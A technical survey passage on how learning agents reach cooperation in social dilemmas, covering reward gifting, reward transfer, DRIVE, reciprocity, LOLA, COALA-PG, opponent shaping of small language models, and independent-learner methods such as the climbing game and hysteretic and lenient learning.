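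*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) lets agents give each other rewards during training, which makes cooperation less risky without a supervisor forcing them to be altruistic. The stag hunt from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose an agent that hunts hare gives 1 point of its reward to a partner that hunts stag alone. The stag hunter then gets 1 instead of 0, and the hare hunter gets 2 instead of 3. Hunting stag is now the better choice if an agent is more than 50 percent confident that its partner will hunt stag too, down from 75 percent without the gift.

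### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary trial and error is poorly suited to finding useful gifts. The giver pays at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the payment, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent called LIO that takes this delay into account. Besides its policy, it has an incentive function, a neural network that observes what the others do and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

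1. The agents play an episode, and each adds the payments it receives to its own reward.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own original reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The last step works backwards through the recipient's learning. Let η_i be the settings of agent i's incentive function, θ_j the settings of agent j's policy after its update, J_i the giver's original reward and L_i the total it paid. The giver follows the gradient

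Σ_j (∂θ_j/∂η_i) · (∂J_i/∂θ_j) − α · ∂L_i/∂η_i

The first factor measures how much a change in the reward given shifts the recipient's policy, and the second measures how much that shift is worth to the giver. The weight α sets how heavily the cost counts.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the giver cooperates and offers η for cooperation, and the recipient cooperates with probability q. The recipient gets 3 + η for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so a learning step of size 0.1 changes q by 0.1 × (η − 2). Raising the offer by 1 therefore adds 0.1 to q, which gains the giver 0.3 because the recipient's cooperation is worth 3 to it. The average payment also rises by q, which adds αq to the giver's charge. With α = 0.1, that is at most 0.1, so the giver keeps raising its offer. If α were 1, the giver would start cutting the offer once q passed 0.3, even if the payments would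 have brought more cooperation later. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the charge can drive payments to zero before they have a measurable effect, and that their method looks only one learning step ahead.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never earned a positive total. Agents with a simple "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely over 20 runs. LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned almost as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward, though the researchers ran this test only five times.

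The outcome was less equal when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. Recipients in this system can't reject a reward, and the researchers leave open how to stop an agent from using rewards to exploit others.

The basic method also requires access to the other agents' policies. A decentralised version estimates those policies instead, but agents using it solved Escape Room more slowly. It still requires data on the other agents' observations, actions and rewards, which competing owners would rarely disclose.

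### The smallest transfer that works

Agents can avoid deciding on each payment separately by agreeing in advance to exchange a fixed share of everything they earn. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This is the mixed reward from the last section with w = 1 − s, except that reward actually changes hands. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma can keep at most 60 percent, which gives these payoffs:

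| Each agent keeps 60% | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If each agent gives the other 40 percent of its reward, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 whether it cooperates or defects, so exchanging slightly more makes cooperation the better choice. When both cooperate, each hands over about 1.2 and receives the same amount, so neither loses anything by the agreement.

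Such promises can also resolve the dilemma between owners. Suppose one owner promises slightly more than 40 percent of its agent's reward and the other promises nothing. The first agent still defects, but the second now cooperates to earn its share. The first owner gets almost 3 and the second just over 2; if neither promised, each would get 1. If both promise, each gets 3. Each owner therefore does better by promising, whatever the other does. Unlike prosociality, in which an agent cares about its partner's reward, sharing reward makes the partner care about the agent's.

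This result depends on the payoffs. In the paper's own prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings 4 instead of 5, and the smallest share that works is a quarter. If only one owner promised a quarter, both agents would defect and that owner would end up with 0.75 instead of 1. An agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs would be safer.

In larger groups, equal sharing can waste reward on agents whose actions don't affect the giver. Suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to give the next agent 3. If they share equally with everyone, each can keep at most 25 percent of its own reward for cooperation to be worthwhile. They can keep 75 percent, however large the ring is, if each shares only with the agent whose cooperation it depends on. A linear program can find the best shares for any such game, but the number of combinations it must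 check doubles with every added agent.

### Incentives when rewards drift

Unlike a percentage, a fixed payment doesn't adjust when all rewards grow or shrink. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In our prisoner's dilemma, the tokens raise the reward for mutual cooperation to 3 + 2x. If only one agent cooperates, it gets x and the defector gets 5 − x. Cooperation is a best reply to a cooperator if 3 + 2x ≥ 5 − x and to a defector if x ≥ 1, so a token of 1, the usual value, is just enough to meet both conditions.

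If all the original rewards are multiplied by ten and the token stays the same, an agent facing a cooperator gets 32 for cooperating and 49 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. The underlying dilemma is the same, but the token is now too small to make cooperating the better choice. In general, for cooperating to be at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does, x must be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3, and both grow in proportion to the rewards.

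Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, which replaces the token with differences between the agents' rewards. After every step, the agents exchange numbers:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

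Suppose an agent defects and gets 5, while its partner has been exploited for so long that its average reward is 0. The partner replies with 0 − 5 = −5, which lowers the defector's reward to 0 and raises the partner's to 5. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, because it earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. If the partner had been cooperating successfully until then, its average would still be 3 and it would reply with −2. The defector would be left with 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. If all rewards were ten times larger, the differences would be too.

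The experiments covered four games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a 12-agent version of Harvest, and two- and four-agent versions of a coin game. In the coin game, an agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with ordinary learning, LIO, MATE and inequity aversion, running each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training. For two of the games, they also used published results for LOLA-PG and POLA-DiCE, in which an agent influences its opponent's learning through its own play.

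With stable rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. MATE was slightly more cooperative in Harvest, and DRIVE in the four-player coin game. Altmann and colleagues then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways:

| Change in rewards | DRIVE | MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Rise steadily to five times their original size | Hardly affected | Holds up only in Harvest |
| Decay to about 2% of their original size | Hardly affected | Deteriorates |
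| Start at ten times their original size and rise in steps | Hardly affected | Deteriorates |
| Swing up and down while shrinking | Dips, then recovers | Deteriorates and doesn't recover from dips |

MATE sometimes did worse than ordinary learning. LIO coped with all four changes in the four-player coin game, but its performance fell in the other games. Its payments were capped at a level chosen for the original rewards, such as 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so they could also become too small. Inequity aversion never beat ordinary learning in either coin game.

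The token threshold explains why MATE fails when rewards grow, but not why it also fails when they shrink, since a token of 1 should then be more than enough. Perhaps the tokens then outweigh the game's own rewards. The proof and the experiments cover only changes that affect all agents equally. Altmann and colleagues mention worn sensors as a possible cause of drift, but a worn sensor would usually affect only one robot.

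### Payments as messages

The method that Altmann and colleagues call "completely decentralized" needs no controller, but it does need communication. At every step, agents tell one another how much they have earned.

It is less clear whether gifts and learned incentives count as communication. Lupu and Precup exclude communication between agents, but a gift that arrives just after an agent has left an apple on the tree can teach it that leaving apples brings rewards. LIO's rewards are designed to teach the recipient which actions the giver values. Both convey information much as messages do, even though the agents don't have to interpret any words.

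A designer can limit this exchange to training. DRIVE's policies choose actions without reading the messages, so the agents can stop sending them once learning ends. Agents that keep learning after deployment need to keep exchanging messages.

The numbers must also be true, and someone has to apply them. In DRIVE, the defector's own program subtracts the penalty from its reward, and an owner could delete that line of code. If the reward is money, someone has to keep accounts, and they may not balance. For example, when a defector earns 5 at the expense of two neighbours that earn nothing, the formula takes 5 from the defector and gives 5 to each neighbour. The extra 5 is harmless in a training program, but someone would have to pay it if the money were real.

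### Refusing, withholding and lying

The next table shows what happens in DRIVE when one agent defects, the other cooperates and has an average reward of 0, and one of them breaks the rules. Altmann and colleagues analyse the cases in the first three rows, and the last two follow from their formula.

| Behaviour | Defector gets | Cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | 0 | 5 |
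| The defector sends no request | 5 | 0 |
| The cooperator sends no reply | 5 | 0 |
| The defector claims to have earned 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The defector claims to have lost 10 | 15 | −10 |

Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that sends no requests gives up the benefits of the exchange. But a reply raises an agent's reward only when its neighbours' averages are higher than the number it sent. An agent could therefore send requests after poor results and stay silent after a profitable defection.

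A larger group copes better with missing replies because the lowest reply counts, so one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that has sent a request. This rule also lets a single dishonest neighbour penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong. Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that defects and never sends requests. If all the agents ignore the protocol, they return to ordinary learning and may all defect.

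### Contracts

In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) list judging who will stick to an agreement as one of the skills that agents need with unfamiliar partners. A binding contract to exchange rewards makes this judgement less important, because neither agent can withhold its share afterwards.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* compares several kinds of contract. A contract that prescribes actions has to specify what each agent does in every situation, which makes it laborious to write and hard to enforce. A contract to share rewards needs only a set of percentages, agreed once before the game starts. The agents then choose their own actions without having to discuss them.

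Courts can enforce such contracts between people or companies. Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain, can make payments automatically when certain conditions are met. Agents could also submit programs to act for them, and each program could inspect or simulate the others before committing. The strictest form of cooperation without communication is meant to work without institutions like these. The shared reward must also be something all agents value equally, and the enforcer needs to know what each agent actually earned. A blockchain can record a transfer of money, but it needs a trusted sensor to report how many apples a robot picked.

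Agents may also have good reasons not to sign a contract. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by driving straight if the other swerves. In the paper's version, a driver that is sure the other will swerve expects a payoff of 4 without a contract and 3 with one, so it refuses to sign. And if a task needs only two of three agents to cooperate, equal sharing can't determine which agent to leave out, so the agents have to agree on that before they can sign a contract that specifies it.

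## Reciprocity, and agents that allow for each other's learning

Agents that meet again and again can do without contracts. If each can see what the other did, it can cooperate with a partner that cooperated and defect against one that didn't. The rewards stay as they are, and a selfish agent cooperates because its behaviour now affects how its partner will treat it later. (The same reasoning can lead competing sellers' pricing programs to keep prices high.)

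### How patient the agents must be

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose two agents play this game repeatedly under a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, an agent compares

always cooperating: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

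defecting now: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. One can also read γ as the probability of another round. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the gain from defecting once divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection.

Milder retaliation deters defection only if agents are more patient. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, resumes cooperation as soon as the partner does. An agent facing it can therefore defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment and return to mutual cooperation. The agent gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in both rounds, so tit-for-tat deters this only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, which means γ must be at least 2/3.

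The argument fails if both agents know which round is last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any γ. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, so the agents still have to find a good one.

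### Tit-for-tat and misread moves

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a second tournament with 63 entries. *Evolutionary games on graphs* attributes this partly to the strategy being easy to recognise, since the best reply to it is to keep cooperating.

Tit-for-tat does well without beating its opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) repeated a larger tournament 50,000 times. Tit-for-tat never won the tournament or even a single match, because it either draws through mutual cooperation or is the second to defect. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) confirms that tit-for-tat was a leading strategy among the original entries. But several entries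 that had finished in the middle rose to the top when the organisers added errors or more varied opponents.

Errors are a serious problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two cooperating agents misreads the other's move as a defection, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second error can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If every move is equally likely to go wrong, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, and each agent averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. If errors are rarer, the pair takes longer to reach this average but still reaches it.

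Generous tit-for-tat repairs the damage by forgiving a defection with some probability g, so each round has a probability g of ending a feud. However, an agent that forgives too often can be exploited. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2, and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. To deter even a very patient partner, 3(1 − g) must be at least 2, so g can't exceed 1/3. At g = 0.3, if one move in 100 goes wrong, two generous agents average about 2.97 per round.

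Contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment for its own accidental defections without hitting back. This helps when an action goes wrong, but not when the partner misreads a cooperative one, because then neither agent knows there was a mistake. A third strategy, Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Wu and Axelrod tested all three in 1995 against the 63 entries, with an error rate of 1 percent. The generous and contrite versions did well and Pavlov did poorly. Pavlov cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects, which is one of its weaknesses.

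### Allowing for the partner's learning

A programmer can install generous tit-for-tat in a game with two labelled moves. Defection is much harder to define in Cleanup or on a road, so designers would like agents to learn reciprocity on their own, but ordinary learners usually don't. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ set to 0.96, well above the 0.5 threshold for sustaining cooperation, yet the learners ended up defecting.

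A small example shows why. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q, starting at 0.5. Agent 1 cooperates with probability 0.5 + d/2 if agent 2 has just cooperated, and 0.5 − d/2 if it has just defected. At d = 0 agent 1 ignores its partner, and at d = 1 it copies every move. While q is 0.5, raising d doesn't change how often agent 1 cooperates or what it earns, so an ordinary learner has no reason to raise it. But raising d does change what agent 2 learns. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 averaged over a long game, agent 2's reward changes with q at a rate of 3.5d − 1.5, so agent 2 learns to defect if d is below about 0.43 and to cooperate if d is above that.

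Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, takes this effect into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected long-run rewards. An ordinary learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂ is the learning step it expects its partner to take next. It therefore changes θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

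The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in its partner's policy by how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which its partner learns. In the example, the first term for d is zero at the start. Each unit of q is worth 3.5 to agent 1, and each unit of d raises the slope of agent 2's reward by 3.5, so the second term is 12.25η and pushes d up. LIO, the incentive-giving agent from the last section, also differentiates through its partner's learning, but it has to give up some of its own reward to influence its partner.

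In Foerster and colleagues' game, each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. At the end of 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. The estimated probability of tit-for-tat play was 81 percent for LOLA agents and 21 percent for ordinary learners. Foerster and colleagues also mixed the two kinds in another experiment. The table gives the average reward of the agent in each row.

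| | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns ordinarily** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner gains by choosing LOLA whatever the other owner does, which was not true of prosocial weights in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that also anticipated its partner's use of LOLA gained nothing more.

But the basic version of the method needs direct access to the partner's policy settings and has to know what the partner is rewarded for. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the policy from the partner's observed moves. In the coin game from the last section, LOLA agents with direct access took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. With the estimate, this fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from agents that take any coin.

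LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces failures of the method to this expectation, since each agent acts as if the other will adapt and neither adapts as expected.

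### Extortion that turns into cooperation

For some years it was unclear why two such agents end up cooperating, since each is trying to steer the other to its own advantage. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that starts with extortion.

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation its partner's best reply while keeping most of the benefit. One such agent cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has exploited it, 7/26 after it has exploited its partner, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always cooperates gets about 1.91 per round, while the agent gets 3.73. Because a partner that always defects soon gets only 1 per round, a selfish learner learns to cooperate.

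Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that observe a partner over many episodes while it learns. They report three results:

- Against ordinary learners, a learning-aware agent learns to extort, even if it starts out always defecting.
- When two agents that have learned to extort then train against each other, both become cooperative. Each is now on the receiving end of a policy that rewards it for cooperating more.
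- A group made up only of learning-aware agents stays stuck in mutual defection. Mixed with ordinary learners, the same agents learn to cooperate with one another.

The ordinary learners are necessary because they respond quickly. By playing against them, a learning-aware agent learns that its current behaviour affects how a partner behaves later. It can't learn this from partners that adjust as slowly as it does.

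This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking some number of ordinary learning steps from the partner's current policy. If it simulates only a few, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, so both pressures are present. After many steps, the simulated partner has become an ordinary learner that gives in to extortion. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned little reward.

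Their own method, COALA-PG, doesn't need the partner's settings or learning rule. It treats the partner's learning as part of the environment and uses trial and error to maximise reward over a whole series of episodes. The difficulty is that a partner usually learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so one action affects its next update only slightly, but that update then affects all B games. COALA-PG credits an action with

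(1/B) · [reward in the rest of this episode of this game + reward in all later episodes of all B games]

If cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 2 now but shifts its partner's update enough to add 0.03 in each of 100 games, the added reward totals 3. An agent that counted only the game in which it acted would compare 0.03 with 2 and defect. When Meulemans and colleagues used an earlier method that gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

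They also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup, over five runs. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and fired at each other less than agents trained with other methods. When paired with ordinary learners, they made the learners do more of the cleaning, but the learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods.

### Varied partners instead of special learning rules

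COALA-PG still requires a designer to divide agents into fast and slow learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), members of the same Google team, dropped this requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents whose neural networks take in the whole history of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, and was not told which it was facing.

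To do well against the simple programs, an agent has to work out what its partner is like during a game and adapt. It therefore learns quickly within a game, even though its network changes only between games, and this makes it open to extortion. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately and found that a new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to extort it, and that two such extorters became cooperative when they trained together.

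Agents trained on the full mixture also learned to cooperate, including those using a standard independent learning method. Cooperation collapsed when the agents trained only against each other. It also collapsed when they were told at the start whom they were facing, because they no longer had to learn to adapt during a game.

No agent needs access to another's rewards or settings in this scheme, but someone has to assemble the pool of partners and train the agents in it. The evidence comes from a single two-player game. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has a related goal of building an agent that learns only from its own reward, resists exploitation and gets a would-be defector to cooperate. Its method relies on a model of the partner.

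### Shaping language models, for good or ill

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried similar methods on two copies of a small language model with about two billion parameters. One copy is an ordinary learner that updates after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updates only after five such games and sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. The copies exchange no text, and each move is a single letter.

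Their stag hunt pays each player 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Without a shaper, nine of ten training runs ended with both models hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, all five runs ended with both hunting stag, and each model averaged about 3.96. The shaper benefits from this outcome because its own reward is highest when both hunt stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a shaper in what they call a cooperative prisoner's dilemma. They raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, while its payoff for exploiting a cooperator was still 4, so the shaper was no longer in a dilemma. It brought its partner to cooperate in every run, earning 5.88 to its partner's 2.86. The result shows that an agent which already prefers mutual cooperation can teach it to a selfish learner, but it is little evidence of whether two selfish agents would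 learn to cooperate. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of one half. This moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

With the original payoffs, the shaper used the same technique to exploit its partner. It averaged 3.96 per round out of a possible 4, while the partner averaged 0.10, far less than the 1 it could have had by always defecting. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped. In the game of chicken, it made its partner swerve almost every time. An agent that keeps learning from its encounters after deployment could be open to this kind of manipulation by a stranger, although the tests cover only one small model and games with two possible moves.

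A method called Advantage Alignment aims to make agents harder to exploit. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets it out, for two agents i and j it replaces agent i's usual learning signal at step t with

A_i(t) + βγ · [Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A_i(k)] · A_j(t)

The advantage, A, measures how much better an agent does after the actions taken at a step than it would on average, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets measures how well agent i has done so far. If it is positive, the method reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it is negative, actions that hurt the partner. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action has an advantage of −1 for agent i and 3 for its partner. If the sum is 2, the signal is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2. If the sum is −2, the signal is −4.

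*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training made language models from several families greedy. Models trained with a version of Advantage Alignment cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors and resisted exploitation, even by agents trained to exploit them. But Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of how well the partner is doing, which is easier to get when one developer trains both agents.

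### Agents that mirror people

Retaliation is harder to target in groups, because an agent that stops contributing to a public fund punishes the other contributors along with the defector. If it can instead choose whom to help, it needs to know how each partner has behaved, and its own experience may not be enough. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents that shared gossip about one another cooperated more than LOLA agents did, though sharing gossip requires communication.

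Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami of Michigan State University asked whether AI agents could make contributing worthwhile for the people around them. Their study appeared in *npj Complexity* in 2026, after a preprint, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024). All 1,024 human players in the study were simulated, although the university's announcement, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), describes AI agents that "override natural human greed". Each simulated player had a probability of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher payoffs left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes.

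Each player shares a public fund, like the one described earlier, with four neighbours. If the fund multiplies contributions by r, a contribution of 1 returns r/5 to the player who made it, so the player recovers the contribution only if r is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some of the neighbours with AI agents under three policies.

When the agents always contributed, the simulated people behaved as before. The agents added to everyone's share, but a player's own contribution still returned only r/5. When players could set how often the agents contributed, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Only agents that copied the player changed the players' behaviour. If a share ρ of the four neighbours are copying agents, a player that contributes adds 1 + 4ρ contributions to the fund instead of one, so contributing pays when

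r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ)

| Neighbours that copy the player | Smallest r at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 1 of 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 1.67 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.25 |
| All 4 | 1 |

At r = 2, a lone contributor gets back 0.40 of the 1 it contributed. If two agents in the group copy its decision, the three contributions return 1.20 to it. The simulations matched the formula closely.

The copying agents have an advantage over tit-for-tat because they match the player's probability of contributing in the same round. To do this, they must know that probability in advance and without error, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is unrealistic. The model also builds each group around one player, whom all the agents copy. In a real group with several people, an agent would have to choose whom to copy or respond to the average, and each person would have less influence. The players' payoffs also don't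 subtract what the agents contribute, which someone would have to supply.

In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) ran an online experiment in which groups of three people and one bot played a repeated public goods game. They conclude that cooperation depends on how group members behave, not on whether the bot is presented as a human or an AI.

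## What goes wrong when agents learn separately

Agents that learn separately can miss a good outcome even when they all get the same reward and none of them gains by defecting. The reward may be highest for the right joint plan, but the agents still have to find that plan, and each learns from rewards that depend partly on what the others are doing at the time.

### The moving-target problem

Much of the research on this problem uses Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate, Q(a), of what each action a is worth. Whenever it tries the action and gets a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

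Q(a) ← (1 − α)·Q(a) + α·r

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a reward of 10 raises an estimate of 5 to 5.5. In a game with many steps, the agent keeps separate estimates for each state, and in place of r it uses r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A single agent in a world with fixed rules eventually learns the correct values if it keeps trying every action and lowers α at a suitable rate.

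This guarantee fails when other agents are learning too. Suppose two robots play the two-door game from the first section, and the second robot goes left 80 percent of the time. The first robot learns that left is worth 0.8 and right 0.2. If the second robot then learns to prefer right, these estimates become wrong, although the doors and the reward have not changed. The second robot may even have switched because of something the first one did. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

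Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that an agent whose reward drops can't tell why. A partner may have changed its policy or tried a random action, or the game itself may be random. Random actions become a bigger problem as the team grows. If each of n agents independently takes a random action 5 percent of the time, the probability that at least one is doing so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for two agents, 40 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100.

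Separate learning is still attractive because it needs little memory. If seven agents have six actions each, separate learners store a total of 42 estimates per state, while a table of all their joint actions would need 279,936.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed how two agents with identical interests can learn to choose actions that lead to a poor outcome. In their climbing game, each agent chooses a, b or c, and both get the payoff in the table cell for their pair of choices.

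| Climbing game | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose a. But early in training the partner is still choosing more or less at random, and the row agent's average payoffs are then

a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33

b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67

c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

For the row agent, the action needed for the best outcome has the lowest average. The column agent's averages are −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c, so it also starts to favour c. If its partner splits its other choices equally between b and c, the row agent does better with a than with c only when the partner chooses a more than 61 percent of the time. The column agent's threshold is 65 percent. Neither agent will choose a that often while both are moving towards c.

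In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, both learners first settled on action c, for a payoff of 5. While exploring, the row agent found that b earned 6 when its partner chose c, so it switched to b. The column agent then found that b earned 7 when the row agent chose b, and it switched too. Both stayed with b, because an agent that tries a while the other chooses b gets −30.

Claus and Boutilier proved that learners that gradually explore less will almost surely reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. They also tested agents that could see their partner's actions and kept a separate estimate for every joint action. These agents did little better because, to choose an action, they still had to weight their estimates by how often they expected their partner to take each action. This gives roughly the same averages that agents learn without seeing their partner's actions.

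A difference reward doesn't help here either, since it leaves the row agent's average for a exactly 8 points below its average for c.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning

Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for agents that can't see their partners' actions. Two years later, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed a simple remedy, which is to ignore bad results. Each estimate starts at the lowest possible reward and can only rise:

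Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

The reasoning is that a low reward probably came from a partner's mistake, which the partner will learn to avoid. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates for actions a, b and c rise to 11, 7 and 5, and the column agent's rise to 11, 7 and 6. Both agents prefer a after playing it together once.

Optimism alone would not solve the two-door game, because both doors would end up with an estimate of 1. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a second rule, under which an agent changes its preferred action only when another action's estimate is strictly higher. The first time both robots happen to go left, they both come to prefer left, and they keep preferring it even after they discover that right is just as good. The rule gives them a convention without any messages, but only if both follow it and get the same reward at the same moment.

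With these two rules, agents provably find the best joint policy in any deterministic, fully cooperative Markov game. The guarantee fails when rewards are random. In one variant of the climbing game, both agents choosing b gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so a remains the better choice, but an optimistic agent remembers the 14. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, optimistic agents found the best joint action in every trial of the original game but in only 7 percent of trials of this variant.

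Matignon and colleagues had earlier proposed a compromise called hysteretic learning. The agent uses the learning rate α when a reward is above its estimate and a smaller rate β when it is below. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.01 and the partner still chooses at random. Good results then pull ten times as hard as bad ones, and the row agent's estimate for a settles where the two pulls balance:

10 × (11 − 6.67) = (6.67 − 0) + (6.67 + 30)

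The estimates for b and c settle at about 4.8 and 4.2, so a now looks best. But if two such agents both choose b in the random variant, they value it at about 12.7 when it is worth 7. Because 12.7 is more than the 11 they could get from a, they have no reason to switch. A larger β would reduce the error, but would also make the agents more sensitive to their partners' exploration.

Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. In the version by Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, every action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 percent each time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from good results. It learns from a bad one with probability

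1 − e^(−1/(θT))

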